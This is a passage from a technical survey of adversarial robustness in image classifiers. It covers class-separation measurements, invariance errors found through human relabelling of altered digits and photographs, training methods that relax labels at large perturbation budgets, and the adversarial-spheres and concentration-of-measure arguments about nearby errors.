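This problem has partial solutions. People can judge the altered images, although this is slow and expensive. Testers can also use changes that preserve content by construction. Shifting a digit by one pixel doesn't change which digit it is, and changing only the background leaves the strokes intact, so testers don't need a perfect distance to use these changes. Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting families of such changes and leaving some out of training, to test how well a classifier handles kinds it wasn't trained on. This tests only the changes that someone has thought of, but it doesn't assume that all changes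 that preserve content are small.

The proof also concerns only distances that are right for every image. It rules out a perfect definition of "same content" that testers could write down before anyone has solved the recognition problem, but it doesn't rule out a rough distance that is occasionally wrong and still far better than ℓ2.

### Real collections have wide gaps

One set of measurements seems to contradict this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the balls that defences try to protect around images of different classes overlap. They were responding to claims that robust classifiers must lose accuracy on ordinary images, which would be true if classes overlapped or nearly touched.

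The nearest training image with a different label was found for every training and test image in four collections. The collections include SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. All distances are ℓ∞.

| Collection | Usual budget ε | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | Training gap divided by ε |
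|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Two balls of radius ε can't overlap if their centres are more than 2ε apart, and every gap in the table is larger than 2ε. The researchers first had to remove a few faulty images. SVHN had one picture that appeared twice with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet had three that each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog. Both also had a few very noisy or mislabelled images. Some papers use a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and the balls are still separate at that size. At 0.4, the balls around the two closest training digits from different classes would overlap.

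Yang and colleagues then prove that such gaps are enough for a classifier to be accurate and robust. Let r be half the smallest gap between classes, and let the classifier give each point the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still within r of its own class. Every other class was at least 2r from the original image, so it is more than r from the moved one, and the classifier still gives the correct label.

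Yang and colleagues showed that neural networks can represent classifiers of this kind. They gave networks access to the test images during training, which an ordinary experiment would not allow. At the budgets in the table, these networks reached robust accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained without this access did much worse, and the best in the comparison kept about 52% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step attacks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from training methods and not from the images themselves.

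Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) support this for random noise in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. They found that training with a little noise slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. However, random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

Park and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues, pointing out that even with a wide gap between classes, a test image can be closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of its own. The poor results of copying the nearest training image's label show how often this happens. This is a fair objection to any claim that pixel distance makes classification easy, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns a classifier that knows the full extent of each class rather than only a sample of training images.

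Yang and colleagues also measured the gaps after shuffling the labels at random. On CIFAR-10, the smallest gap shrank from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Most of the average gap therefore has little to do with classes. Any two photographs are likely to differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, and ℓ∞ distance is the largest of these differences. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data*. They agree that separation between classes helps robustness but note that there is no standard way to measure it on real collections.

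### Why both findings hold

Yang and colleagues' result applies to small balls around the images in a collection. The background attack moves images far outside those balls, since greying 500 background pixels by 0.5 is five times the budget of 0.1 they use for MNIST. A classifier could therefore be perfect inside every ball and still fail the attack. Yang and colleagues also warn that ℓp changes cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

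The distance from an image x to the nearest image of another class in a collection is only an upper limit on ε\*(x), because closer images of other classes exist outside the collection. For example, as a 4 is gradually blended into the closest 9 in MNIST, people stop seeing a 4 somewhere along the way, and may well start to see a 9 before the blend is complete.

The change needed to alter an image's class can be much smaller than the gap in the table. The closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, but when Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, the panel agreed on a new label for 88% of them. With a limit of 0.3, the panel agreed on a new label for 26%.

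The same is true of CIFAR-10. Siedel and colleagues calculate that half the smallest distance between its images of different classes is about 27/255, so by the theorem a classifier can keep every label fixed up to that distance. But Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably led people to mislabel CIFAR-10 images. The theorem's classifier would therefore count as correct under the dataset's labels even where people would label the altered image differently.

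This can happen because a collection covers only part of what people can recognize. MNIST digits are centred and upright, on a clean background. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST, made in the same way, might not contain their altered digits. More images of the same kind would narrow the measured gap somewhat, but they might never include the nearest image that people would assign to another class.

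At larger budgets, balls around images of different classes overlap even within the collections. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal took images from two classes and measured the ℓ2 distance between every pair from opposite classes. When two balls overlap, any classifier can give a point in the overlap only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two images. By matching up as many such pairs as possible, the researchers found the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach under attack.

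This minimum rises with the budget. In practice, networks did worse than the minimum, and adversarial training stopped working for budgets above 3.8 on MNIST. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this type of calculation to more than two classes. In a sample of 200 images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the minimum again rose with the budget, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance.

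A budget of 11.2, which the grey background needs, would be unworkable because balls of that radius overlap if their centres are less than 22.4 apart. The two most distant MNIST images of the same digit are only 13.9 to 16.2 apart, depending on the digit, so almost any two images of different digits would conflict. But a classifier that used the digit and ignored the background would still classify the grey version correctly. The conflict arises because the ball includes far more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

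### Which distant errors matter

The argument requires correct labels on distant images that keep the content. It doesn't require them at every distant point. Take a thick digit drawn with 125 white pixels. An attacker can move it by 11.2 in at least three ways:

- Turning 500 background pixels grey leaves the same digit, so the label must stay the same.
- Switching 125 well-chosen pixels can produce a different digit, so the label should change.
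- Erasing the digit leaves a black square, and no digit label is right.

An attacker who has to keep the content can use only the grey version, so a wrong answer on the black square doesn't help them. It might help someone with no constraints, such as the phone thief. Tramèr and colleagues' labelling oracle puts images like the black square in its garbage class, and most of pixel space probably belongs there too. A classifier could label nearly all of pixel space arbitrarily and still meet the requirement.

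The requirement is less clear in borderline cases. Gilmer and colleagues describe content preservation as a matter of degree, since an image can lose its content gradually as changes become more severe. How much loss is acceptable depends on the attacker's purpose.

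## What happens when a classifier is trained to ignore every change within a large distance?

In adversarial training, a researcher can choose a distance so large that some of the images within it show something else. The training still gives all of them the original image's label. If someone can turn a 3 into a 5 within that distance, the network learns to classify that 5 as a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish this mistake from the more familiar one. Let f be the classifier, O the labelling oracle, and x an image that f classifies correctly. An altered image x\* within ε of x produces

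- a sensitivity error if f(x\*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that the true class is still the same;
- an invariance error if f(x\*) = f(x) but O(x\*) ≠ O(x), and x\* still belongs to one of the k classes.

Without the distance limit, any ordinary 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 would count as an invariance error for every 3 in the collection.

Raising ε reduces sensitivity errors but increases invariance errors, because the larger distance includes more images with the same content and also more images of other classes. Robust accuracy, the usual test, counts invariance errors as successes because it compares every answer with the original label.

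### Digits that people relabel

To find out whether real defences make invariance errors, Tramèr's group needed digits that had changed class within the usual budgets. They wrote one program that makes such digits by changing few pixels. Given a test digit, such as an 8, the program slightly rotates, shifts, shears or resizes the training digits of other classes. It then picks the version, perhaps a 3, that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.

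Many of the differing pixels don't affect which digit people see, so the program groups the large differences into clusters, applies every combination of clusters to the 8, and uses a generative network to estimate which results look like real digits. This halved the number of changed pixels.

A simpler program altered test digits within a limit on ℓ∞ distance. It picked a plausible new class, such as 4 or 7 for a 1, and blended the digit towards an image of that class as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

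Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The table gives the share of altered digits that reached the 70% threshold for a new label.

| Method | Limit | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Program, few pixels | about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| Program | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% |
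| By hand | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 88% |

The program did much worse than the person at 0.4, so its success rates understate how many digits can change class.

### Defended networks did worse than an undefended one

Tramèr and colleagues next gave the relabelled digits to six classifiers and counted how often each agreed with the people's labels. Two of the classifiers were trained adversarially. Another, ABS, compares an image with what a learned model of each digit can reproduce, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white. The sparse defence is meant to resist changes to a few pixels.

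| Classifier | Few-pixel changes | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | ℓ∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse defence | 38% | 19% | 27% |

All six classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits, but every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one in every column. Robust accuracy, the usual score, can be misleading. Binary-ABS had a published robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled digits within that budget.

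The percentages come from few images, since people relabelled only about a fifth of the program's digits at 0.3. Some entries also fall outside the budget a defence was built for, so they don't test its stated claim. Scores are lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because the successful alterations at 0.3 are smaller, and a smaller change is less likely to alter any classifier's answer.

In a further experiment, the training budget ranged from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets had higher robust accuracy but agreed less with people on the relabelled digits. Training improved robust accuracy mostly for changes within the budget, but it reduced agreement with people on larger changes too. For example, a network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3 and none at 0.4, yet it agreed with people less than an undefended network did on digits relabelled at those distances.

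Even networks trained to ignore changes only within distances below 0.1 made more invariance errors than the undefended network. Geometry alone doesn't explain this, because a classifier could in principle keep its label within 0.1 and still change it correctly farther out. Training evidently made these networks less responsive even to changes beyond the distance they were trained to ignore.

### A certificate for the wrong labels

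Some defences come with a proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer. One such defence, from 2019, provably classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4.

On the 100 digits altered by the program at 0.4, this classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. A classifier that always gave the original label would score about the same, since people relabelled 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand.

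The proof correctly shows that the classifier's answer stays the same for every change within the allowed distance. The 87% figure follows only if the true class also stays the same, and at a distance of 0.4 it often changes.

### How an over-robust classifier passes its tests

A classifier that ignores changes of class ought to do badly on ordinary digits, but these ones didn't. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an artificial task. The true class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features of each input matter most:

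- x₁ = z/2, which always reveals the class. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.

In the real world, k is large. If k is 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. But people often tidy the datasets they assemble, for example by discarding odd inputs, which can make incidental features look informative. The model represents this tidying by lowering k to 1 + α, for a small α. If α is 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

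A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ would therefore score 99% on test data from this collection. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy is still 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. But x₁ is only 0.5 away from zero, so an attacker with this budget can always reverse the true class without changing x₂. The classifier then agrees with the oracle on none of the attacked inputs.

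Adversarial training at such a budget favours the wrong feature, x₂. An attacker can flip x₁ within the budget, so a classifier that relies on x₁ fails the robustness test, while one that relies on x₂ passes.

The model also has d other features, each only weakly related to the class, and these produce sensitivity errors. A classifier trained for ordinary accuracy adds up many of these features, so shifting each one by an amount proportional to 1/√d is enough to change its prediction, even though x₁ and the true class stay the same.

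MNIST has features like x₂. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though it should have little to do with it, and it remains a good clue after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. MNIST also has few images near the boundary between two digits, so being over-robust causes a network to misclassify hardly any training examples.

### Training against both errors

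If we know the class doesn't depend on some feature, we can use a form of data augmentation that varies the feature at random during training, so that it no longer predicts the class. Tramèr's group tried this by training against an attacker who first rotated and shifted each digit a little and then changed its pixels within an ℓ∞ bound.

High robust accuracy at large budgets became harder to reach, as expected if it had depended on accidental clues. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, but those trained with large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network.

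Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried the more direct remedy of adding relabelled digits to the training data. They made 500 such digits with Tramèr's program and had ten people label them. The last column of the table below gives accuracy on digits that Tramèr's group had altered by hand.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Attacked digits, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Relabelled digits |
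|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows reproduce the trade-off. Training on the relabelled digits afterwards undid much of the protection against ordinary attacks, while training on both at once kept most of it. But the network trained on both was still worse than the adversarially trained one on attacked digits and worse than the ordinary one on relabelled digits. Each attack column uses only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

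The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used the program's labels instead, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. A larger experiment would therefore need many more human judgements, or a program that can detect when a digit has changed class.

### Small changes that people notice in photographs

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust at large budgets. They expected the same trade-off for photographs once photo classifiers became robust enough. In one ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 change of 22 replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry. They also cited work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

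An edit that swaps one object for another depends on the object being small. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether modest changes could shift what people see in photographs more generally. They used 224 by 224 colour images in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and crab. A typical pair of ImageNet photographs is about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance, and they allowed changes of up to 30. Random noise can be that large without affecting recognition. A change of 30, spread evenly across the image, moves each colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps.

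A gradient search on a neural network produced the changes. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine classes. When the search used an ordinary network, the changes hardly affected people's answers. When it used a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class.

The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen class. With changes limited to a distance of 30, people picked the intended class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the intended class within the same limit had no such effect, so the successful changes depended on directions that the robust network supplied.

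The 60% figure is the better guide to invariance errors, because the 90% includes images that had merely become confusing. People also had to choose one of the nine classes, with no "none of these" option. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, but the study didn't test unlimited viewing time.

A budget of 30 would therefore be too large for these photographs, even though it is less than a quarter of the usual distance between two of them. A network that kept its label for every change within that distance would often disagree with people. The adversarially trained network in the experiment had a budget only a tenth as large.

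Later work has used similar methods to change what people see. *L-WISE* (2024) used small changes to strengthen an image's true class, to help people learn to tell categories apart. The changes sometimes added things that weren't in the original image, such as what looked like a second antelope. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) notes that images in earlier studies often looked unnatural and were hard to recognize. It used an image generator to make more realistic digits that two networks classify differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. These digits had a greater effect on people's judgements.

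### Changed labels at an ordinary budget

Labels can change even within a commonly used distance. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the standard CIFAR-10 test, which allows ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. A set of strong attacks fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked images.

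An image counted as still valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. Some had become ambiguous, but for 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same new answer. The test counts these answers as the network's mistakes because they differ from the old labels.

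Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The researchers estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they correctly classify every image that the network did. There were only three judges, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and hard to make out even before an attack. Still, the judges' accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions than on the originals.

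### Whether robust photograph networks ignore too much

Evidence that adversarial training makes photograph classifiers too unresponsive is mixed. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered ImageNet pictures to look like one class while a network still confidently classifies them as another. Their program starts with a photograph of, for example, a goose and changes it step by step towards a photograph of a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the change that lies along the gradient, so that the network's confidence in "goose" hardly changes, and adds a small correction to keep it high.

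The program worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final image was about 3 from the target photograph in ℓ2 distance for an ordinary ResNet-50, and about 11 for the adversarially trained version. An image 3 away from a terrier but labelled "goose" is also a sensitivity error, measured from the terrier, so the adversarially trained network did better by this comparison.

A second measurement gave the opposite result for one type of network. The group averaged each network's confidence in the original class over blends of the starting picture and two of the final pictures. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, which has a different design. Blends of a goose with two other pictures often have no clear true class, so high confidence in them isn't always a mistake.

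Two later papers suggest that robust networks ignore more of what people ignore. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people labelled altered images that a network treated as equivalent, and they did so more accurately when the network was robust than when it was ordinary. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the number of independent directions among the images that a network confidently puts in one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class.

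Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer directions, but even the most robust remained far from the number for real photographs. Starting the search from random noise probably inflated the estimates, because images that start out different in every direction tend to stay that way. With the modest changes allowed in training on photographs, adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to people in some respects. The clearest evidence of over-robust classifiers still comes from experiments on digits that allowed much larger changes.

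### Loosening the label at larger distances

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that making a classifier robust to small changes need not move the boundary between two classes far. If an attacker can change an image by at most a small distance ε, the best classifier against that attacker has a boundary within a constant times √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the gap is at most a constant times ε.

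The theorem assumes a fully flexible classifier and data that can occur everywhere in the space. Curated datasets such as MNIST don't satisfy the second condition, and Tramèr's group attributes over-robust features to this kind of gap in coverage. A finite-sample version of the theorem needs a number of images that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where ε is the budget and d is the number of dimensions. For MNIST and a budget of 0.1, this is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images.

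In practice, training with larger distances lowers accuracy. With *SORA* (2026), a method for faster adversarial training, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 87.9% at a training distance of 4/255 but 67.7% at 16/255. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 66.9% to 27.1%. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes part of the loss in accuracy to training images whose protected regions extend into areas where ordinary images of other classes lie.

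Several methods relax the requirement that the label stay constant. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes an approach by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli that doubles the change in each attacked image. It then trains the network on the doubled version, using a label from another network trained only on ordinary images. This makes the network less likely to extend the original label too far.

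Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, developed a fuller method called oracle-aligned adversarial training. They focused on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 16/255. In their examples, attacked images look unchanged at 8/255 and often look like another class at 32/255. At 16/255, both kinds occur.

The training budget grows gradually towards 16/255. Up to 12/255, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training. Beyond that, it alternates between two steps:

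1. Attack the network by gradient search. Against a robust network, such attacks tend to make the image look like another class, so the method doesn't insist on the old prediction. The target is α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ), where f(x) is now the network's list of class probabilities, δ is a change found at a reference budget of 16/255 or more, and α sets the balance.
2. Attack the network again, but maximize the loss minus λ times a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares a network's internal responses to two images. This penalty favours changes that leave the content alone, so the target is the prediction on the original image.

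On one large network, the method matched the strongest comparable defence's accuracy on ordinary images, about 85%. It raised robust accuracy from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255, and from 30.9% to 35.3% at 16/255 under attacks that don't use gradients. Addepalli and colleagues chose those attacks because the images they produce usually keep their content.

Removing both new ingredients from a smaller network lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. The stricter training used stronger attacks, which may explain the rise, but some of it could also come from keeping old labels on images they no longer fit. The full method helped most on high-contrast images, where a change of this size is less likely to alter what people see.

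The method uses the network's own predictions in place of the oracle, because asking people to label attacked images during training would be impractical. The results show a better balance between ordinary and robust accuracy, but they don't show whether the network makes fewer invariance errors. Measuring those errors would require a human panel like the one Tramèr's group used for digits.

Later work supports training on weaker attacks for some images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images that an attacker could push across the network's decision boundary with less than a tenth of the 8/255 budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training had almost no effect on robust accuracy and improved accuracy on unperturbed images. Weakening them on all the other images sharply reduced robust accuracy. The training method they built on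 this finding also encourages the network's internal responses to change with the image as long as the final label stays the same.

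## Do rare errors on a high-dimensional data manifold lie close to almost every point?

All the training methods described so far leave a classifier with some errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, in *Adversarial Spheres*, argued in 2018 that in high dimensions, even errors too rare for random testing to find can lie close to nearly every point. They studied an artificial task in which, unlike with photographs, they knew the exact data manifold and the true class of every point on it. (A later version of the paper is titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.)

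### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the origin with equal probability. The data manifold therefore consists of two concentric spheres, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. The network made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

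Next they looked for errors by gradient search. After every step they rescaled the point to its original length, so the search never left the sphere and the true class could not change. This "manifold attack" did find errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average.

That distance is very small for this space. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about √2 (1.41) apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Even the other class is farther away than the errors, since the gap between the spheres is 0.3.

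The researchers also plotted the network's answers on flat slices through the centre. On a slice in two random directions, the boundary between the two answers was almost a perfect circle midway between the spheres. On a slice through a misclassified point, the boundary was badly distorted, and on one slice through two such points, the network misclassified every point of the outer sphere that lay on the slice. Random test points practically never land on slices through misclassified points.

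With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack no longer found any errors after enough training, although some may still have existed. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7.

### Right on average with most coefficients wrong

To see how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby, Gilmer and colleagues tried a simpler design called the quadratic network. It squares the outputs of a single hidden layer and adds them up. If we rotate the coordinates suitably, which changes no distances, the network reduces to 500 coefficients, α₁ to α₅₀₀. It assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

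α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

On the inner sphere, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so this sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to 1.69, so the sum is 1.69 times a weighted average. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. If one coefficient were 1.2, for example, the network would misclassify the points where that axis meets the inner sphere.

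But a random point spreads its weight over all 500 coordinates, so its weighted average is close to the plain average of the coefficients. The network is almost always right if the plain average is well inside the range, even if the individual coefficients are not.

Suppose that half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2 (invented figures). All 500 are wrong, but their average is 0.8. A point on the inner sphere causes an error only if more than 75% of its weight falls on the second half of the coordinates, and the chance of this is less than one in 10¹⁶. But an attacker can start from a typical point, with its weight split evenly, and reach 75% by moving only 0.26.

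Similarly, a quadratic network trained on one million points made no errors on 20 million random points, even though most of its coefficients were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues report 325 such coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ in their text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption.

The same design, trained on 50 million points, learned correct values for all its coefficients and made no errors. But more training does not always help. In another run, which started from correct coefficients, the average loss kept falling while more and more coefficients drifted out of range. After 1,000 steps, the attack could find errors. A network can lower its average loss by becoming more confident on typical points even as it gets rare ones wrong.

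Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that uses only 38% of the input coordinates could still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

### Why a small error set comes close to everything

These experiments tested particular networks, but Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. Let E be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, and let μ be the fraction of that sphere that E covers. The argument has four steps.

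1. **Nearly all of the sphere lies near the equator.** Choose any direction and call it north. The height of a random point above the equator is then one of its n coordinates. The squares of all the coordinates add up to 1, so the square of the height averages 1/n. The height itself follows approximately a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 500 this is 0.045, so about 95% of the sphere lies within 0.09 of the equator.

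2. **A small cap reaches almost to the equator.** A cap is the part of the sphere above some height h. For the cap to cover a share μ of the sphere, h must be about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve quantity exceeds with probability μ. For 1% it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the cap starts at a height of only 0.10. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a 1% cap starts at 0.98, close to the pole.

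3. **Most points are therefore close to the cap.** A typical point is near height 0 and has to move north by only about h to enter the cap.

4. **No other error set of the same size is farther away on average.** This follows from the isoperimetric inequality. The oldest version, as Ford and colleagues explain, concerns areas in the plane. A circle gains less area than any other shape of the same size when we add a thin border around it. On a sphere, caps have this property. So at least as many points lie within any given distance of E as lie within that distance of a cap of the same size.

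The average distance from a random point to the nearest error, d(E), is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

The formula is approximate because it uses the bell curve. Gilmer and colleagues checked it by measuring the distance from a million random points to actual caps, and the results closely matched the formula.

In 500 dimensions, if a classifier has a 1% error rate, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, however the errors are arranged. Doubling this limit requires reducing the error rate to about 1.6 in a million, and tripling it requires about 1.5 in a trillion. The limit also shrinks as dimensions are added, to about 0.01 in 50,000 dimensions at the same 1% error rate.

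The theorem sets only a maximum for the average distance to an error, and a real network's errors could be much closer. Gilmer's group trained 60 networks, four from different random starts for each combination of three designs and five training-set sizes. They measured the error rate and the average distance to an error at several points during training. The distance was always close to the maximum for the measured error rate, and a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters followed the same curve as the quadratic network.

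This comparison covers only networks that made enough errors to show up among a million random points. The first network made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there was probably below 3 in 10 million. A cap covering that fraction of the sphere would be about 0.22 away, compared with the measured 0.18.

### What the theorem implies for robustness

On this dataset, a defence that leaves the error rate unchanged can increase the distance to errors only up to the limit set by the cap. Most of the trained networks were already near that limit, so they could become much more robust only by becoming more accurate.

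Gilmer and colleagues also conclude from the same inequality that, if a classifier is reasonably accurate, a typical misclassified point has a correctly classified point nearby. Most errors are therefore "adversarial" in the sense that a small change would fix them. They conclude that a defender cannot hope to detect adversarial examples by a feature that distinguishes them from ordinary errors.

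Robustness is still possible under the theorem, because its bound sets no limit when the error rate is zero (Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite). For example, a rule that compares a point's length with 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere and withstands any change smaller than 0.15, including changes that leave the sphere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) therefore overlooks the zero-error case when it describes the spheres result as covering even an optimal classifier.

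Methods that must learn from examples can also do well. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method yields a nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres from a modest number of training points, even under attack. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails, because a random point on the outer sphere typically lies 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from points on the inner sphere. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) also uses the spheres as a test case. Its general method turns an accurate classifier into a robust one, but guarantees protection only against changes smaller than the best possible error set would allow.

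### The same argument in other spaces

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument doesn't need a sphere, or even an exact isoperimetric inequality. It needs only concentration of measure. Let a(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half the probability. In a concentrated space, a(b) falls quickly as b grows. The proof extends the error set in two stages:

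1. Choose b₁ so that a(b₁) is smaller than the error rate. Suppose that at least half of all points were farther than b₁ from every error. Call these points S. Since S holds at least half the probability, all but a share a(b₁) of the space lies within b₁ of S. The errors make up more than that share, so some error must lie within b₁ of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S, so more than half of all points lie within b₁ of an error.
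2. The points within b₁ of an error now hold more than half the probability themselves. If the attacker can move a further b₂, all but a share a(b₂) of the space is within reach.

The same proof works for many spaces, including the solid cube, the Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, and any space whose coordinates are independent. In the last case, the share of points where more than k coordinates must change to reach an error is at most e^(−k²/n)/μ.

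If a classifier has a 1% error rate on images whose pixels are all independent of each other, as in television static, an attacker could cause errors on 99% of 28 by 28 images by changing at most 85 of the 784 pixels (11%) in each. For 224 by 224 images, changing at most 680 of the 50,176 pixels (1.4%) would be enough. This limit grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is a smaller fraction of a larger image.

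These proofs show that nearby errors exist, but not that an attacker can find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find them in polynomial time when the space has independent coordinates and the error rate isn't negligible. Polynomial time means that the computation needed does not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Theorems about changes of label

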